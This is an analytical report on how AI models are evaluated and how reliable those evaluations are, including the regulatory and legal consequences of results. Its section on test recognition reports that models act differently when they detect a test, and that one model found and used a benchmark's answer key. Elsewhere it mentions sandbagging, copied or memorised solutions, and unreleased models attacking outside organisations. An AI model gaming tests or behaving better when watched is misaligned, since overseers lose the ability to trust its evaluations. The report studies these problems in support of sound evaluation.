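The Commission told the news service MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. This reading would bring many unreleased models under the Act, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, said that judging case by case doesn't give companies enough legal certainty.

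People familiar with the inquiry gave Bloomberg a narrower argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument might be easier to defend if the company was already selling related models and should have assessed the risks of developing the next one. It would be harder to apply to a start-up with nothing on the market.

Uuk told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. This is persuasive as policy, since an attack by a prototype does its victim just as much harm. But a court has to interpret the text as passed, and lawmakers wrote the exemption to protect research. Lagodinsky thinks the law would need an update if the broad reading of the exemption proved correct.

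### Should regulators do their own testing?

A regulator's own tests avoid the conflict of interest that affects most other evaluations, because a regulator such as the AI Office has nothing to gain from a model's sales. The regulator can also give models from several companies the same test under the same conditions, which makes their scores comparable.

But governments have their own interests. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, so readers may wonder whether it would judge DeepSeek and an American company equally strictly. The EU faces pressure from the United States. President Trump threatened it with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Publishing the methods and results would help outsiders judge whether such pressures had affected an evaluation, but the EU's rules don't require publication.

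Access is a stronger reason for regulators to evaluate models themselves than independence, because companies can hire honest evaluators, but only a law can force an unwilling company to open its systems. Governments may also have classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators can't use.

#### Cost and expertise

The main practical objection is that regulators don't have enough people. The AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff in the summer of 2026. If they divided their time equally among the four risks in the Code of Practice, each risk would have nine people to cover all companies. MLex reports that the Commission has already sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the office's resources weren't keeping up with its tasks.

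The office can get help from the Scientific Panel and from contractors such as METR. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But most panel members have other jobs, and the same few specialists are in demand at AI companies. An evaluation by inexperienced staff could give the same false reassurance as a weak audit.

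Because of these limits, a regulator can't sensibly repeat all of a developer's tests, but it can repeat a few without announcing which ones. Developers would then have a reason to report every result accurately, since any of them might be checked. Article 92 makes this harder for compliance checks because it requires that information be insufficient, so the AI Office can't test a model simply to keep a provider honest. For models that pose systemic risk, it can probably achieve much the same by investigating the risk.

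#### Security

Critics can also point out that testing creates a security risk. Criminals and hostile states would value a stolen copy of an advanced model's weights, and every organisation that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. The EU's regulation requires outside experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols. It also allows evaluators to work on the provider's own computers, so they would often not need a copy of the weights. The provider could then watch the tests more easily, which would make the ban on logging more important.

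AISI's experience shows that a public evaluator can also cause the kind of incident it is trying to prevent. Its staff had good reasons to switch off the filters and allow internet access, since tests under tighter limits might have understated what the models could do. But they did not reconsider those choices quickly enough as the models improved. A regulator that demands the same depth of access needs containment at least as good as it would expect from the developer. With the AI Office's present staff, maintaining that containment would leave even fewer people to run the tests.

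## How far evaluation results can be trusted

When a developer, a hospital or the AI Office tests a model, the result covers only that test. Their decision depends on a broader claim, such as "this model is safe to release" or "this model is fit for our hospital". Getting from the result to the claim takes several steps, and each can fail.

Suppose a hospital is considering a language model that answered 90% of medical exam questions correctly, and a developer wants to release a model that scored below the danger threshold on a biology test.

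| Step | "Fit for this hospital" | "Safe to release" |
|---|---|---|
| The score is sound | Would the model get 90% again, on questions it had never seen? | Would it still score low with better prompts? |
| The test measures the right thing | Do exam questions measure clinical judgement? | Do biology questions measure how much the model helps in a real laboratory? |
| The test covers enough | Do the questions include patients like the hospital's own? | Does the test include every serious route to a weapon? |
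| The result carries over to real use | Will the model do as well with hurried, incomplete notes? | Will the model behave the same way when nobody is testing it? |
| The result is good enough | Is one wrong answer in ten acceptable? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |

The last step is a judgement about acceptable harm, while the other four depend on evidence.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. AI evaluators also try to measure such qualities, including "reasoning" and "safety". The GSM8K benchmark, for example, is meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses school word problems and counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the official one. A model may pass without reasoning well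 if it has memorised the answers, and it may fail because it put a correct answer in the wrong format.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of benchmarks deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced relevant benchmarks for language models. They found that:

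- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 59% of the papers therefore had a contested definition or none.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- About 39% chose at least some of their questions because they were easy to obtain.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

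When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The review also stops at 2024 and covers published research, not the confidential tests that developers use for weapons risks. But it is good evidence that buyers shouldn't assume a benchmark measures what its title suggests, even if the benchmark was published at a leading conference.

Convenient questions can also leave gaps in coverage. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. Medical exams have a similar weakness, because their questions usually state the relevant symptoms, while real patients may forget to mention them.

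### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It gives a model a bug report and the code of a real open-source project. The model has to fix the bug without seeing the automated tests that check the fix. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

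- In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct fixes over details that the bug report didn't specify. One required a function with a particular name that the report never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The audit covered only hard problems, so its 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If a model needs inside knowledge to solve any of those 82, the highest score it can get without it is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

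The benchmark had also leaked into training data, because its problems and solutions come from public code that many developers train their models on. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software.

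Leakage therefore made the effect of the faulty tests worse, because a model that had seen the answers could guess what those tests required. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting them. OpenAI competes on such scores, so it isn't a neutral judge, but *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's problems had errors.

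#### The replacement

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, while human engineers identified 249.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed only about 144, so they must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents' review found to be broken. One explanation is that some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Another is that some models copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

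#### Passing the test and doing the job

A fix can also pass a fair test and still not be good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes. To adjust for their strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

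Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some rejected changes were merely untidy, while others didn't fix the bug or broke other code.

METR's study shows that a benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean a company can hand over 60% of its bugs to a model. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, since they had only one attempt and none of the feedback that human programmers normally get. The study also includes no model newer than 2025.

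### Getting the same result twice

An evaluation is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get the same result. This is hard because the score depends on both the model and the software around it. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools, test environment and limits it uses for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores rose significantly. Companies have also left out different sets of problems because some wouldn't run on their computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

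El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that even the spacing of the text can shift a model's score considerably. If an agent's instructions leave out a file location that the grading program expects, the test measures whether the agent can guess that location.

Chance adds more uncertainty. Suppose two models each score about 80% on 500 questions:

- Standard error of one score: √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018
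- Standard error of the difference: √2 × 0.018 ≈ 0.025
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 0.025 ≈ 0.05

A lead of less than five points could easily be luck, although comparing the models question by question would usually reduce the margin of error. Bean and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed ranked models without checking whether the differences could be luck.

Reproducible results can still mislead. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 before running its own tests for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. That is useful evidence that OpenAI reported its score honestly. But about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so the score is of doubtful value even though both organisations measured it accurately.

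### Narrow and general-purpose systems

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that lawmakers expect too much of evaluations because they learned about them from narrow systems, such as credit-scoring tools. Evaluations of narrow systems can have three useful properties:

- They can be targeted, because the developer built the system for a known task.
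- They can be well-scoped, because the system accepts a limited range of inputs for a limited range of uses.
- They can be reproducible, because different evaluators can use the same cases, correct answers and measure.

A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, which may have little to do with how well the model drafts a contract. Each deployer also changes the model's behaviour through prompts or fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues say that testing the model alone falls into a "framing trap", because it leaves out the people and institutions that help determine whether the model does harm. They criticise SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, for requiring developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm.

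The contrast between narrow and general-purpose tools is convincing for everyday uses. An employer can learn a lot about a CV-screening tool by testing it on a few hundred CVs, but no sample could represent everything people ask a chatbot. A narrow task doesn't guarantee a good evaluation, though. Epic's sepsis model had one task and a fairly clear outcome, yet its developer and the Michigan researchers got very different results when they evaluated it.

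Evaluators can also test a general-purpose model more narrowly. A hospital can test one version of a model, with one prompt, on one job, such as summarising discharge letters. A developer can test for one dangerous ability, such as breaking into a browser. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, when the risk is severe and plausible and comes from the technology itself, and when rules about its use wouldn't work. Some weapons risks probably meet these conditions. Their argument is therefore stronger against general certificates of safety than against tests for one use or one danger.

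### What a model can do and what it usually does

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) distinguishes how a model could behave from how it would behave. To find out what a model could do, evaluators have to try to draw out more of its abilities, for example with better prompts, extra tools or further training. They have to study its usual behaviour by testing the model as ordinary users would find it.

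A model can look safer than it is when evaluators confuse how readily it complies with harmful requests with what it can be made to do. According to Paskov and colleagues, Meta tested how readily Llama 3 complied with such requests but did not account for people removing the safeguards, which can be done cheaply by fine-tuning. The results were therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the model.

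Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who can try ten times has a good chance of at least one success:

- Chance of at least one success in ten: 1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A hospital using the same model for an equally difficult task would see it fail four times out of five. So a regulator could reasonably consider the model dangerous at a task even if it fails too often to be useful to a customer.

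### When a model recognises a test

Models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. If they behave better, the test makes them look safer than they are in use.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gets 0.5. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best. The study does not show whether models try to tell tests from real use when nobody asks them to, or whether they act on what they conclude.

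Developers have found signs that models do both. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, collect several examples:

- Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of the real conversations it examined.
- Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a question came from a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it.
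- OpenAI and Apollo Research changed how much a model reasoned about being tested. With less of this reasoning it did more covert things, and with more of it, fewer.

The OpenAI and Apollo experiment is the strongest of these, because it changed the model's reasoning and observed the effect on its behaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on models with downloadable weights in which adding or removing statements about being tested changed the answers little or not at all. It also cites evidence that models can pick up knowledge about evaluations in training and act more safely without mentioning a test. Evaluators therefore can't rule out the problem by searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test.

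The problem may be growing. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters more for some claims than for others. If a model builds a working exploit during a test, it can build one, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often a model misbehaves is less reliable, and a claim that the rate stays below a limit can be wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model acts deceptively in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, so the model passes a test it should fail.

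Why a model recognizes a test also matters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the task from clues in the test environment. If a model suspects a test because the task is unusually dramatic, it would probably be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, so the test result could still be a fair guide. But a fake-looking company website is a clue the model won't encounter in real use, so the result may not carry over.

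### Which weaknesses matter for which purpose

A flawed test can still be useful if its flaws don't affect the decision.

| Purpose | Most serious weaknesses | Less serious weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Random variation that hides real changes; tests that reward cheating | Faulty questions that stay the same between versions |
| Choosing a product | Leakage that favours one product; different test set-ups | Questions that are equally unfair to every product |
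| Using a system in one hospital | Cases unlike the hospital's own; unreliable performance | Poor coverage of tasks the hospital doesn't need |
| Ruling out a dangerous ability | Weak prompting; refusals; deliberate underperformance | Errors that make the model look more dangerous |
| Certification | Faulty questions, leakage, poor coverage or test recognition | Few |

According to El Filali and Bedar, developers checking that a change hasn't damaged a model care more about the direction of the score than its level. If a model's score on SWE-bench Verified falls from 75% to 65% after a change in training, something has probably gone wrong, even if 82 of the problems are faulty.

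Certification depends on a model's absolute score. Suppose a regulator required 85% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the benchmark's problems are faulty, so a model could hardly pass unless it had memorised the answers. The requirement would therefore favour developers whose models had seen the answers.

### What the remedies can fix

#### Better reports

Two recent proposals would standardise how companies report evaluations. Eval Factsheets, the questionnaire from Bordes and colleagues, has 27 questions about a test, including who made it, where its data come from, who or what grades the answers, and whether the questions may have leaked. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of one model's results on many tests, in a format based on a review of 68 papers about problems in reporting.

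An attempt to fill in cards for three models from public documents found large gaps. The only safety score found for OLMo 2, an open model, was an average across six sets of questions, which could hide a bad result on one of them. Alibaba announced that Qwen3's training covered 119 languages but didn't make clear which ones had been tested. When announcing Gemini Flash 2.0, Google mentioned an internal safety review but gave no specific findings.

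Such forms make missing evidence easy to notice, which helps buyers and regulators ask better questions, but they can't make a bad test valid. EvalCards also calls for a named team to answer challenges to a company's claims by published deadlines, which would make it more useful for accountability than a form alone. But Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards help their readers.

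#### Stated uncertainty

Reporting a margin of error takes little effort, yet few papers use statistics. But the usual margin covers only chance. A score on SWE-bench Verified could have a margin of three points and still be wrong by much more because of faulty tests and leakage. Evaluators should therefore describe these other possible errors, even when they can't put a number on them.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes using statistical models from psychology to estimate how well benchmarks measure an ability. For example, researchers could compare results from many benchmarks for mathematical reasoning to estimate how well each one measures it. This could expose a benchmark whose results don't fit the others, but not a fault they all share, such as test questions leaking into training data.

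#### Standard protocols

Paskov and colleagues wanted an EU taskforce of independent researchers to maintain standards for evaluating general-purpose models and keep them up to date. The standards would cover sample sizes, checks for leakage, how much effort to put into eliciting a model's capabilities, and software that lets other institutions run the same test, among other things. Such standards would have prevented some of the differences between companies' SWE-bench results.

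A protocol could also require fresh questions, an independent check of the answers and a fixed number of attempts. But fresh questions are expensive to write, and scores on different sets of questions are harder to compare over time.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a protocol to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Auditors give the model the same tasks in a setting that looks like a test and in one that resembles ordinary use. The more the results differ, the less auditors can trust those from the test-like setting. The protocol works for everyday tasks such as coding, but it is much harder to apply to tasks that exist only as tests, because auditors have no ordinary use to imitate.

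#### Evaluation in use

Observing a system in real work avoids many of these problems. The cases are the deployer's own, new questions can't have leaked, and there is no artificial test for the model to detect. METR took a step in this direction by using maintainers as reviewers, and they found faults that the automated tests had missed.

The drawback of learning about a model from its use after release is that any mistakes can harm real people. That may be acceptable for a tool that drafts letters for a doctor to check, but nobody should wait to see whether a model helps someone make a weapon. For the worst risks, tests before release remain necessary, and the best response to the tests' weaknesses is a larger safety margin.

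### Who chooses the tests

Even with better methods, someone has to decide what is worth measuring. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that a few rich institutions decide this for everyone else. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which asked disproportionately about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks. Developers then improve their models on those questions, and researchers who work on less common languages get less attention and money.

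Conflicts of interest can also make evaluation results less trustworthy. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark made by Epoch AI, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. The two organizations kept their partnership secret until o3's release and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the company had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results.

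Branford and Kraft think the public and many users are powerless in this system because they must rely on scores they can't check or challenge. A review for the European Commission's research centre supports their concern about incentives. It listed misaligned incentives and gaming among nine systemic problems with benchmarks, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures.

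The critique's claim that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders goes too far. METR found a large gap between models' benchmark scores and the usability of their code, but still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. Models have also made progress that doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark, such as GPT-6 Astra's working attack on a widely used browser.

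Public benchmarks also give outsiders some power to check evaluation results. METR could investigate what a pass on SWE-bench Verified meant because the problems and tests were public. Without such tests, a small company or a hospital would depend even more on the vendor's word. This openness also allowed the answers to leak, so the best arrangement may be a public method with secret questions held by a body that doesn't sell AI.

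Branford and Kraft also worry that laws such as the EU's AI Act turn benchmarks into official standards. But the Act doesn't name a benchmark or a pass mark, so regulators can still insist on tests that suit the people a system affects. They could also make evaluators disclose who paid for a test and who saw the questions in advance, and fund tests in languages that developers neglect.

Deployers can also choose their own tests. A hospital whose patients mostly speak Swahili can test a model on questions in Swahili if it has the staff and money, regardless of what popular leaderboards measure.

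## What happens after an evaluation

How good an evaluation has to be depends partly on what someone wants to do with it. A buyer can turn down a product after one bad test, while a regulator that imposes a fine may have to defend its evidence in court. Findings lead to consequences by four main routes:

| Route | Who uses the finding | What they must show | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
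| Regulatory measures | The European Commission, national authorities, state attorneys general | Usually that the company broke a duty; for some EU measures, that the model is dangerous | The regulator |
| Enforcement against false claims | Consumer protection agencies | That a claim was false, misleading or unsupported | The agency, though the company needs evidence before it makes the claim |
| Liability in court | People who were harmed | That unlawful conduct caused the harm | The person suing at first, then sometimes the company |
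| Buying and insuring | Customers and insurers | Nothing | In practice, the seller |

### Regulatory measures

The EU has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to meet its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. That concern can be about what the model can do, so a provider may have to act even if it has broken no rule. If the provider offers a remedy, the Commission can make the offer binding and end the matter.

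A fine requires more. The Commission has to find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, withheld information, refused access to a model or ignored a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

- Turnover of €20 billion: 3% is €600 million, so the maximum is €600 million
- Turnover of €400 million: 3% is €12 million, so the maximum is €15 million

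The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission's evaluators therefore have to keep records that judges can follow years later.

A dangerous model could stay on sale during this process. Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the European Commission's procedural rules, allows interim measures before proceedings open, including an order to keep a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning the evidence looks sufficient before the company has fully answered it. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. One alarming test result might help meet this standard even though it couldn't support a fine.

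But an interim order still depends on a breach. Suppose a provider has run every test the Act requires, and a government evaluator then finds that the model can help a novice make a weapon. The Commission could ask for changes under Article 93, but it might not be able to use the faster procedure.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if the agreed changes don't work, if the company supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider, and they have a right to comment before the Commission closes a case that began with their complaint. A small firm with good test results of its own can therefore use them to support a complaint against a much larger supplier.

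Once the postponed duties apply, national authorities will be able to order corrections, withdrawals and recalls of high-risk systems such as CV-screening tools. They can act even against a system that complies with the Act if it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

#### Penalties in the American states

American laws on frontier developers mostly punish companies for breaking their own promises or hiding information. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same amounts as Illinois's SB 315. In California and New York, only the attorney general can bring a case, so people harmed by a model can't sue under these acts.

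For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%. A state could count several violations, but the penalty alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release. A public finding that a company had skipped its own safety tests might do more damage, because customers and investors would hear about it.

The attorney general's task is fairly simple in principle. The state has to prove only that the company skipped a test it promised in its framework, not that the model is dangerous. An Illinois auditor's report may already describe the missing test. It is much harder for California to act against a dangerous model if the company kept all its promises, because SB 53 gives the state no express power to take the model off the market.

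### Enforcement against false claims

Two American cases about advertised accuracy show how much evidence consumer protection agencies need to act against a false claim.

#### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. Independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against the company and a proposed settlement.

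According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the tool was trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing accurately, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing text. The tool may have worked well on essays, but the FTC faulted Workado for making a claim about many kinds of text with evidence for at most one.

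The director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said the tool "did no better than a coin toss", which may be unfair to Workado. The FTC's legal analysis describes the 53% as the tool's accuracy on non-academic text written by AI. If the testers used only such text, the figure doesn't include how often the tool mislabelled human writing as AI-written. If, for example, the tool was right about 98% of human texts, its accuracy on an equal mix would be (53 + 98) ÷ 2 = 75.5%, much better than a coin toss but still far below the claimed accuracy.

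The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when Workado made it, so the agency didn't have to rely on the 53% alone. The "unsubstantiated" allegation helps the agency most, because a company that advertised without competent and reliable evidence can lose even if nobody measures the true accuracy. The agency still has to prove its case if the company fights. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the evidence, and the FTC needed only "reason to believe" that the company had broken the law to issue its complaint.

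The FTC approved the final order 3–0. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its AI detection products without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. It had to email customers about the settlement and must send the agency compliance reports. The order included no fine, but each future violation could cost the company up to $53,088. Most of the order lasts 20 years.

Other companies can't be sure what evidence would satisfy the agency. The law firm Crowell notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing, and expects them to require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

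#### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' care and drafts notes for their records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement made up by an AI. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton called the company's figures "likely inaccurate", and the two sides settled in September 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denies any wrongdoing and stands by its figures.

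A rate this low is very hard to verify. If reviewers find no severe errors in a random sample, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the size of the sample:

- Summaries needed, with no severe errors: 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000
- Reading time at two minutes each: 600,000 minutes, or 10,000 hours

That is about five years of full-time work for one doctor. Pieces reduced the work by picking summaries at random, having a second AI flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and sending only those to a physician. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but the measured error rate depends on how many severe errors the second AI catches. If it misses half of them, the true rate is twice the measured one.

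The attorney general interviewed Pieces and obtained extensive documents on its calculations but, unlike the FTC in the Workado case, didn't publish a competing error rate. Pieces told Healthcare Dive that the industry has no standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. So the two sides could disagree about the figure partly because there was no agreed definition of a severe error.

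Under the settlement, Pieces must explain the definition and method behind any accuracy figure it advertises, and tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. According to the National Law Review, the settlement also refers to substantiation by an independent auditor. Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none. The obligations last five years, though the company can ask to end them after one year. The definition is probably more useful to a hospital than a fine would have been, because the hospital can use it to repeat the measurement on its own notes.

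#### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC is now using the same powers on much larger companies. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). It wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and follows the disclosures that unreleased models had attacked outside organisations during testing.

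With both sets of documents, the agency can compare what a company knew from its tests with what it told customers. If the company advertised strong safeguards while its own evaluators were reporting that the safeguards failed, those reports could become the main evidence of deception.

The attacks themselves are harder to address under consumer protection law, because the hacked organisations weren't relying on an advertisement. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it would have to show that consumers suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition didn't outweigh it.

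On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs models. The FTC has announced no finding against either company.

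On the day the FTC sent its demands, state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. OpenAI's safety tests could matter to both sides, since they may show how well those protections worked and when the company knew this.

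### Liability in court

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Tests can help either side. A hospital that tried a sepsis model on its own patients and warned staff about the model's weaknesses has evidence of care, while one that skipped a check most others do will find it harder to argue that it acted reasonably. A hospital that found a serious fault and did nothing is probably in the worst position, because the test report proves it knew about the fault.

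California's employment rules apply similar reasoning. Since October 2025, the state's civil rights regulations have treated anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence when someone claims discrimination through an automated hiring tool. A court can consider the quality, recency, scope and results of the testing, and how the employer responded. Employers must also keep the data from such tools for four years.

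The rules don't require a test or set a pass mark, but they make it risky to have no evidence of testing. If the employer whose CV tool selected group B at 0.70 times the rate of group A had investigated the gap, changed the tool and tested again, it could use all three steps in its defence. A two-year-old audit of an earlier version would help much less. If the employer had filed away the audit that found the gap and kept using the tool unchanged, that audit would be some of the applicants' best evidence.

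#### Mobley v. Workday

A federal case in California is testing how much of such evidence applicants can obtain. Workday sells software that many employers use to manage hiring, including a feature that compares an applicant's skills with a job's requirements. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* allege but have not yet proved that its AI screening is more likely to reject people who are Black, disabled or over 40. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* reports that the court has let the case go ahead on behalf of a wider group of applicants.

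The plaintiffs asked for the data from Workday's own bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on May 29, 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney–client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the tests were done for legal advice, and the company hadn't given the data to a regulator. Workday had published a fact sheet stating that it tests for bias, but the judge held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit didn't waive the privilege.

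A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who say that bias harmed them. The ruling comes from one magistrate judge and depends on how Workday organised its tests. A company that used the same results to improve its product or to satisfy New York's audit law would have a weaker claim to privilege.

The plaintiffs also asked for data about the people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers, which their experts could have used to measure selection rates themselves. The judge refused this too, because Workday had no legal right to get the data from its customers on demand. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) points to the contract, under which each customer owns its content. But some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to work this out together.

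The plaintiffs did get Workday's official filings about its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so the filings may show whether it knew of possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for the test results, since the make-up of a workforce also depends on who applied, who accepted a job and who stayed.

#### Dividing responsibility

An employer is still subject to discrimination law when it buys its hiring tool from a vendor. Whether the vendor is also liable has been a harder question. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that the vendor, Workday, was an employment agency, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it recruited candidates. The court accepted that Workday could plausibly be its customers' agent, because those customers had delegated to it part of the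 traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. California's employment rules take a similar approach to companies that screen applicants for an employer.

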